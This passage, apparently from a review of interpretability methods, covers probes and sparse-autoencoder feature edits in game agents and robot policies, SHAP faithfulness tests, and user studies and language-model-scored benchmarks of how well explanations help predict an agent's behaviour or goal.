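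The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route. Their success rate averaged about 30%, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points, so at least one of the five random probes must have diverted the agent in most of the levels. Apparently, disturbing the representation of the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid them, whatever the vector represents. The clearest result is for the box's route at the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked. The 200 levels of each type contain only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions.

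Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through its first 50 million training steps. The more accurately the probes decoded the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent solved when given five idle steps. This fits their account, although probe accuracy and the benefit from idle steps could both have increased because the agent was getting better at the game.

Removal tests on the board could not have produced this evidence, because deleting a box creates a different puzzle and the choice between two routes isn't marked on any square. But the study depended on a good guess about the concepts and on a network whose layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

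### Features that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder, a method that researchers developed largely on language models, looks for concepts without a list to start from. Networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes several. The autoencoder is a second, small network that describes a list of activations x as a sum of a few learned directions uᵢ:

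x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, and αᵢ says how strongly feature i is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions instead set a limit on the number of active features.

Suppose there are two activations and three learned unit-length directions: horizontal, vertical and diagonal. The activations (3, 3) can be written as 3 times the horizontal direction plus 3 times the vertical, or as about 4.2 times the diagonal alone. The coefficients total 6 in the first case and 4.2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the diagonal. If the network had represented two separate features, the autoencoder would replace them with a third that the network didn't represent.

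Several groups applied this method to vision-language-action policies in 2026. These policies learned largely from human demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to agents trained on rewards. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, first checked how much the reconstruction loses. At layer 16 of a policy called OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations. But when the policy ran on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its success rate fell from 68% to 0%. Small errors can make OpenVLA output almost no movement, and the next camera image then looks the same, so the arm stays where it is.

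π0.5 still succeeded more than 95% of the time with reconstructed activations. To avoid the problem in OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues moved to its last layer and changed only the part of the activations that belongs to the chosen feature, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They looked for features that switched on or off at recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object, then set one feature at a time to zero. The table shows the average success rates:

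| Where the feature was | No edit | Event-related feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The event-related features matter in OpenVLA and in the action part of π0.5, but this doesn't show that they represent particular events. Zeroing a feature selected for one task hurt performance on other tasks almost as much as on that one, and in the action part of π0.5, zeroing features chosen only for being highly active did just as much damage. The lack of an effect in the vision and language part is also hard to interpret, because several features may carry the same information. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect for 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations, depending on the policy.

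Gentler edits can be more informative than edits that make the agent fail. Jin and colleagues amplified two features in π0.5 by a factor of 1.5, and the arm lifted bowls 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher while still completing every trial. One of the two features came from the random control group, so a feature can have a specific effect that its ranking didn't predict.

### When a feature does the opposite of its name

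Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, set stricter rules for naming features. They fixed a list of concepts beforehand, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name counted only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, including in runs they had not used to choose the name. Neither individual neurons of OpenVLA nor an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy gave any valid names.

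Ahmed and colleagues then held named features at a fixed multiple of their highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding random features at the same multiple had little effect.

In π0.5, the same kind of edit moved the arm the wrong way. Activating a feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while activating random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions from ordinary probes, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a mistake in the name. The feature may act like a brake, active during movement along +x but working against it. Whatever the reason, an engineer who assumed from the name that the feature causes this movement would be wrong about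 the direction of its effect.

Ahmed and colleagues also used named features to explain failures. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, a language model can report that the policy closed the gripper too early. These reports identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of concepts, a limit that probes share.

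The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. An earlier study by Swann and colleagues concluded that most features in such policies are memorised, meaning that they respond to particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues object that the study averaged the activations for all parts of the input before fitting the autoencoder. Averaging can destroy information that the policy needs. When Grant and colleagues passed π0.5's activations through an autoencoder that averaged over the planned actions, the policy's success rate was 3%, compared with 81% when the autoencoder handled each action separately.

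### Edits that replace too much

A large edit to a network's activations has a clear effect but may be weak evidence of what the network represents. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them when it was given another. π0.5 then followed the path from the recorded task almost every time. On a physical arm, the inserted activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random vectors of the same size produced it in 1 of 48. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

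They conclude that the policy represents tasks as movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they replaced the activations in the last two of the action part's 18 layers, for all 50 planned actions and at every step, so almost no remaining computation could have taken the new scene into account. A robot that replayed a recording of its motor commands would also reach for the old position, even if it had used vision to find the object when the recording was made.

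Edits can also create activations that never occur in normal operation. Holding a feature at or above its recorded maximum for a whole run is as artificial as covering part of a frame with a black square. The feature may have a different effect at normal levels, so researchers should also test small changes and activations copied from real runs, as Mini and colleagues did.

### Scoring features instead of editing them

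Testing thousands of features in complete robot runs takes a long time, so a score that predicted the effect of an edit would be useful. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can provide such a score, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features.

They trained a probe on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features. They then increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The rank correlation between the average SHAP scores and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither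 statistically significant.

This doesn't mean that SHAP misdescribed the probe. It explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2, which may not use the features that the probe uses. Averaging also removes most of the information about direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (mean activation in the tested reviews − mean activation in the background reviews)

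Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so the two means differ mostly by chance. With a weight of 2 and means of 0.30 and 0.32, the score is −0.04, even though the feature makes the probe's answer more positive. The probe's plain weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP scores for individual reviews also contained some information about direction, but their correlations with it were only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

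Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the text so they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. The image maps that Zhou and colleagues tested had a similar weakness with missing watermarks.

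SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method, when applied to the neural-network probe, agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. So an engineer who trusts features because attribution methods agree on them still has to edit those features to test them.

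## Studies with people

Editing a network's activations can show whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it helps anyone. An engineer might read a correct explanation and still predict the agent's behavior incorrectly. To test whether explanations help, researchers show them to people and give those people a task, such as predicting what the model will do. They first ran most of these studies on supervised models.

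### Predicting a classifier's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much five explanation methods improve simulatability, which is people's ability to predict a model's behavior. They recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two networks, one that judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

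One of the methods was LIME. Another, Anchor, looks for a short rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. A third edits the input step by step until the answer changes. The fourth is a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, called prototypes, and shows the closest one. The fifth combines the other four. The students took two kinds of test:

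- **Forward simulation:** They studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** They saw an input, the model's answer and an edited version of the input, and predicted the answer for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

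The students had to predict the model's output on inputs that the explanations never covered, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so a student who always gave the correct label would do no better than chance in the forward test.

Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy for incomes by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±8.8). For reviews, none of the methods had a clear effect. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (±8.6) in the counterfactual tests, but not in the forward tests.

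Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons of this kind, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. Only the results for LIME on income data and for prototypes in counterfactual tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about one such result in 20, so this is weak evidence that any of the methods helped. But as Hase and Bansal point out, the intervals are too wide to rule out moderate benefits.

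The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. They gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, but these explanations improved accuracy by only 0.3 points for incomes and 3.8 for reviews. For reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may therefore be slightly related to accuracy, but they would be a poor substitute for the test.

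One example shows how a true explanation can fail to help. The model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the reason. The edited review described the film as "teary" instead, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it gave the students no information about the edited review.

### Noticing a classifier's mistakes

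People often want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe a model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 online studies with 50 people each to test whether explanations help with this. The models made predictions about images of birds or everyday objects. GradCAM and BagNet explained them with heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree matched parts of the image to prototypes from the training set.

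In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues left out the names of the classes so people had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds, in percent. Guessing would give 25% in the last two columns.

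| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct class when the model was right | Picked the correct class when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

People believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. However, nobody judged the predictions without seeing explanations, so people may have believed them because they assumed that a computer is usually right.

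A convincing explanation of a wrong answer may still be faithful. A network that confuses two species of sparrow may really have relied on the wing that the map highlights. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked people which of four classes the model had chosen, a question that bears more directly on faithfulness. BagNet's maps are faithful by construction, because the network adds up the evidence in each class's map and chooses the class with the highest total. People only had to find the map with the most red. Even so, they succeeded only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

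On average, people rated their own understanding at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once they learned how they had done. Although the explanations had barely helped them find mistakes, people said they would choose a model with explanations unless one without them was more accurate by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the studies for hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class, although many of these models don't work that way. The poor results may therefore partly reflect the presentation. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so showing everything might not have helped either.

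*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. According to Kim and colleagues, the participants first studied a model's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output for new images without explanations. The usefulness of a particular attribution method varied widely between scenarios, so success in one is weak evidence of success in another.

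According to Kim and colleagues, both projects found that automatic scores for heatmaps poorly predict how well people perform. In their own studies, the scores measured how well a map located the object in the photograph, and they barely correlated with people's confidence in the prediction. These scores are a weak measure of faithfulness, though, because a faithful map may highlight the background.

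### Comparing agents and describing their strategies

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied how well 124 non-experts understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split the agent's predicted reward by type, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both had a significantly better mental model of the agent than the group that saw neither.

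Anderson and colleagues conclude that both explanations were needed. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it didn't test whether people with both did better than people with only one. Huber and colleagues describe the same study as finding a significant benefit from the bars alone and a nearly significant one from the maps alone (p = 0.086). In both accounts, the maps were the weaker explanation. Huber and colleagues add that maps gave no clear advantage when people had to predict the agent's next action.

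Huber and colleagues ran a study with 133 people to compare the effect of which clips a video summary includes with the effect of drawing maps over them. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One received the ordinary game rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra reward whenever a ghost caught it. Each participant saw summaries of all three agents in one of four formats. The clips showed either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or typical moments of play, with or without green LRP maps.

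Huber and colleagues picked out the important moments by comparing the highest Q-value with the second-highest instead of the lowest. Two of the agents hardly ever used some of the nine possible moves, so their networks probably hadn't learned sensible values for those moves.

For each agent, participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it and described its strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for incorrect ones. They also watched pairs of agents and chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they chose the one that scored higher in the game.

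| Summary | Points for objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Clips of important moments helped people identify the right objects, with or without maps. They also helped people choose the better agent, although this improvement was significant only without maps. The maps did not significantly improve performance on either task.

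When the clips showed typical moments, adding maps halved the average number of points. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965. This implies a p-value of about 0.035 for the claim that the maps did harm. Nobody had predicted harm, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs a new study before anyone relies on it.

The written descriptions offered a more encouraging sign. Among people who watched clips of important moments, those who saw maps scored 2.13 for their descriptions, compared with 1.50 for those who did not (p = 0.088). Those who saw maps more often wrote that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key, so this result also depends on whether those two were right about what the agents used.

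Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. In pilot studies, some agents had not yet learned what was important, so their maps were bright in many places. Some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to consider more information. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps are harder to interpret for agents than for classifiers. To understand a map of a photograph, a person only has to recognise the highlighted object, but with an agent they also have to work out how that object affects the agent's later behaviour.

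Puri and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by having people solve chess puzzles with help from explanations. Gyevnar and Towers cite this as an example of measuring what a person achieves with an agent's support. The experiment is a poor test of faithfulness, because a map that marked the right pieces would help the player even if the program had chosen its move for other reasons.

### Identifying an agent's goal

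Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used a question with an objectively correct answer. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** a reward for every dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** a reward for every energy pill, and for every ghost eaten while the pill's effect lasts.
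- **Survive:** a reward for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** a penalty for every time step alive.

They showed 100 people a frame of the game with an explanation of what one of the agents would do, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, so there were 400 answers per type. One type was a dataset-similarity video, which shows what happened after a similar moment in the agent's training. The others were a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming the agent's next action, and a SARFA map.

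After every answer, people stated how confident they were. After each set of four questions, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it had been to identify the goal and how well they had understood the explanation. The third column of the table combines the answers that people marked as "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
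| Similar-situation video | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 36.7% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 27.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 23.9% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give an average score of 25%, and about 5 in 100 people who guessed would get at least three of the four questions right. With the videos, 44 people got at least three right, compared with 9 for predicted rewards, 8 for the next action and 5 for SARFA.

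Accuracy varied widely between goals. With predicted rewards, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance for the other three. Only that agent had negative predicted rewards, so the minus signs distinguished it, but about half the answers were still wrong. With the next action, people did best on the surviving agent, at 46.5%. But they chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers (36%) across all agents, so much of this apparent success comes from a preference for that answer.

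With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect an agent with a certain goal to look at certain things, and choose the wrong goal when the network relies on different things.

The SARFA maps could still have been faithful despite this result. SARFA explains why an agent prefers its next action to the alternatives, and agents with different goals may use the same object to choose their next move. An agent whose goal is to survive and one whose goal is to eat dots both have to detect a ghost in the next corridor. Faithful maps would highlight the ghost for both agents, so a person could not use the maps to tell them apart.

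The success of the videos also calls for caution, because people may have inferred the goal simply by watching the agent play. An ordinary clip of the trained agent would have been a useful control. It might have done just as well, or better, since the training recordings can be out of date.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. With the videos, they were right in 31% of the answers they marked "unconfident" and 60% of those they marked "very confident", but with the next-action sentences, accuracy fell from 29% to 21%. People also reported understanding the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, although they were right far less often. They gave the predicted rewards the lowest ratings for ease and understanding, but had the second-highest accuracy with them. Ratings alone would therefore have wrongly ranked the next-action sentences above the predicted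 rewards.

Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the survey included no attention checks. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which would make even a good explanation harder to interpret. Each person answered only four questions for each type of explanation, too few to learn much about individuals. These problems probably lowered the scores, but they don't easily explain why people were confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

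### A language model as the reader

Studies with people take time, so some researchers have a language model read the explanation and predict the agent's behaviour. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built one such test, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It uses Crafter, a game where an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained one agent to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Each of the test's 41 cases combines an agent, a moment in the game and a question, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

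The scoring has four steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation, the question and a description of the moment in the game.
2. It writes five predictions. Each one consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state that would test the claim, and the action that the agent should then take.
3. A program makes each change and runs the agent's policy on the result.
4. The faithfulness score is the share of the five predictions that match the agent's actual action.

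Given the explanation that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high, the language model might predict that the agent will move away once its health is low. This prediction can be checked against what the policy does, which is an advantage over asking a language model whether an explanation sounds right.

Kim and colleagues also introduced FAX, a method that makes similar checks before the user sees the explanation. A language model collects evidence from tools such as SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state, or by searching for a change that would make the agent act differently. It rewrites the answer without the claims that failed. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. A language model also judged informativeness and fluency.

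| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no fixed procedure | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Same procedure as FAX, without checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A language model with knowledge of the game, but no access to the agent's network beyond the prompt's description, wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but most of the predictions that followed from them were wrong. Giving it tools barely helped. To check whether FAX does better only because it writes a second draft, Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on and rewrite the same drafts without testing any claims. FAX scored 0.22 higher than this control (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

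Part of the advantage may come from FAX's similarity to the test, because FAX edits the same game state that the scoring program later edits. If its explanation mentions that the agent still moves left without any wood, the language model doing the scoring can use that result as one of its predictions. In a separate test on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but in Crafter a prediction earns full credit whenever the action matches. They also acknowledge that they had no control that made the same number of extra queries to the agent without using them to test particular claims.

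The predictions used to test an explanation depend on the explanation itself, so one that describes a few simple habits may get easier predictions than one that describes a complex strategy. The score of 0.46 is therefore not the share of true statements in FAX's explanations. It would also help to know how well a reader could score by always predicting the agent's original action, since many edits probably don't change that action.

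The scores also depend on which language model does the scoring. With a smaller model from the same family, FAX's score fell to 0.28 and that of the tools' raw output to 0.17. FAX still came first, but its lead shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. Kim and colleagues did not check whether people would make better predictions with FAX's explanations, and explanations that help a language model may confuse people.

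Their results on tabular data show another way a simulated reader can go wrong. The models predicted outcomes such as diabetes and reoffending, and a random explanation would score 0.5. A language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70, probably because it could guess the models' predictions from general knowledge. When Kim and colleagues removed each model's most important feature and retrained it, the score without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (they give both figures), while FAX scored 0.71. Hase and Bansal had guarded against a similar problem in people by including equal numbers of wrong and correct predictions.

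### Choosing what to measure

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people do with them. Ratings measure what people prefer, but they can depend on the participants and the wording of the questions. An objective measure, such as how often people identify the agent's goal, is easier to repeat and to compare between studies. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, because comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can show who holds a strong but false belief about the agent. Someone with such a belief may be worse off than a person who saw no explanation.

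They also recommend including a group without an explanation in every study. In some cases, that group could see a plain statement of the agent's next action. The study of Ms. Pac-Man agents included such a statement as one of its four explanations, and the SARFA maps did no better than the baseline if that statement is treated as the baseline.

People can correctly predict an agent's next action without understanding its goal, because agents with different goals often take the same action. This limits prediction as a test of understanding, even though it is objective, easy to set up and has a clear right answer. Gyevnar and Towers describe a game in which a soldier moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton. A soldier trained only to kill skeletons might also move north. A person could predict this move and still not know whether the soldier would abandon the villager to chase another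 skeleton.

Asking people to identify the agent's goal avoids this problem, but a researcher then needs several agents trained on different rewards, and the explanation can't state the goal without giving away the answer. Knowing the goal is also not enough to predict where an agent will fail. Someone who knows that a robot is trying to deliver parcels may still not expect it to drop one at the first bend.

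Average accuracy over many steps can hide the same gap. If someone predicts 95 of the robot's 100 actions correctly, mostly by guessing that it will keep going straight, all five mistakes may come while the robot is gripping the parcel. Researchers could use closed-loop tests to find the steps that affect the outcome, then ask people to predict the robot's actions at those steps.
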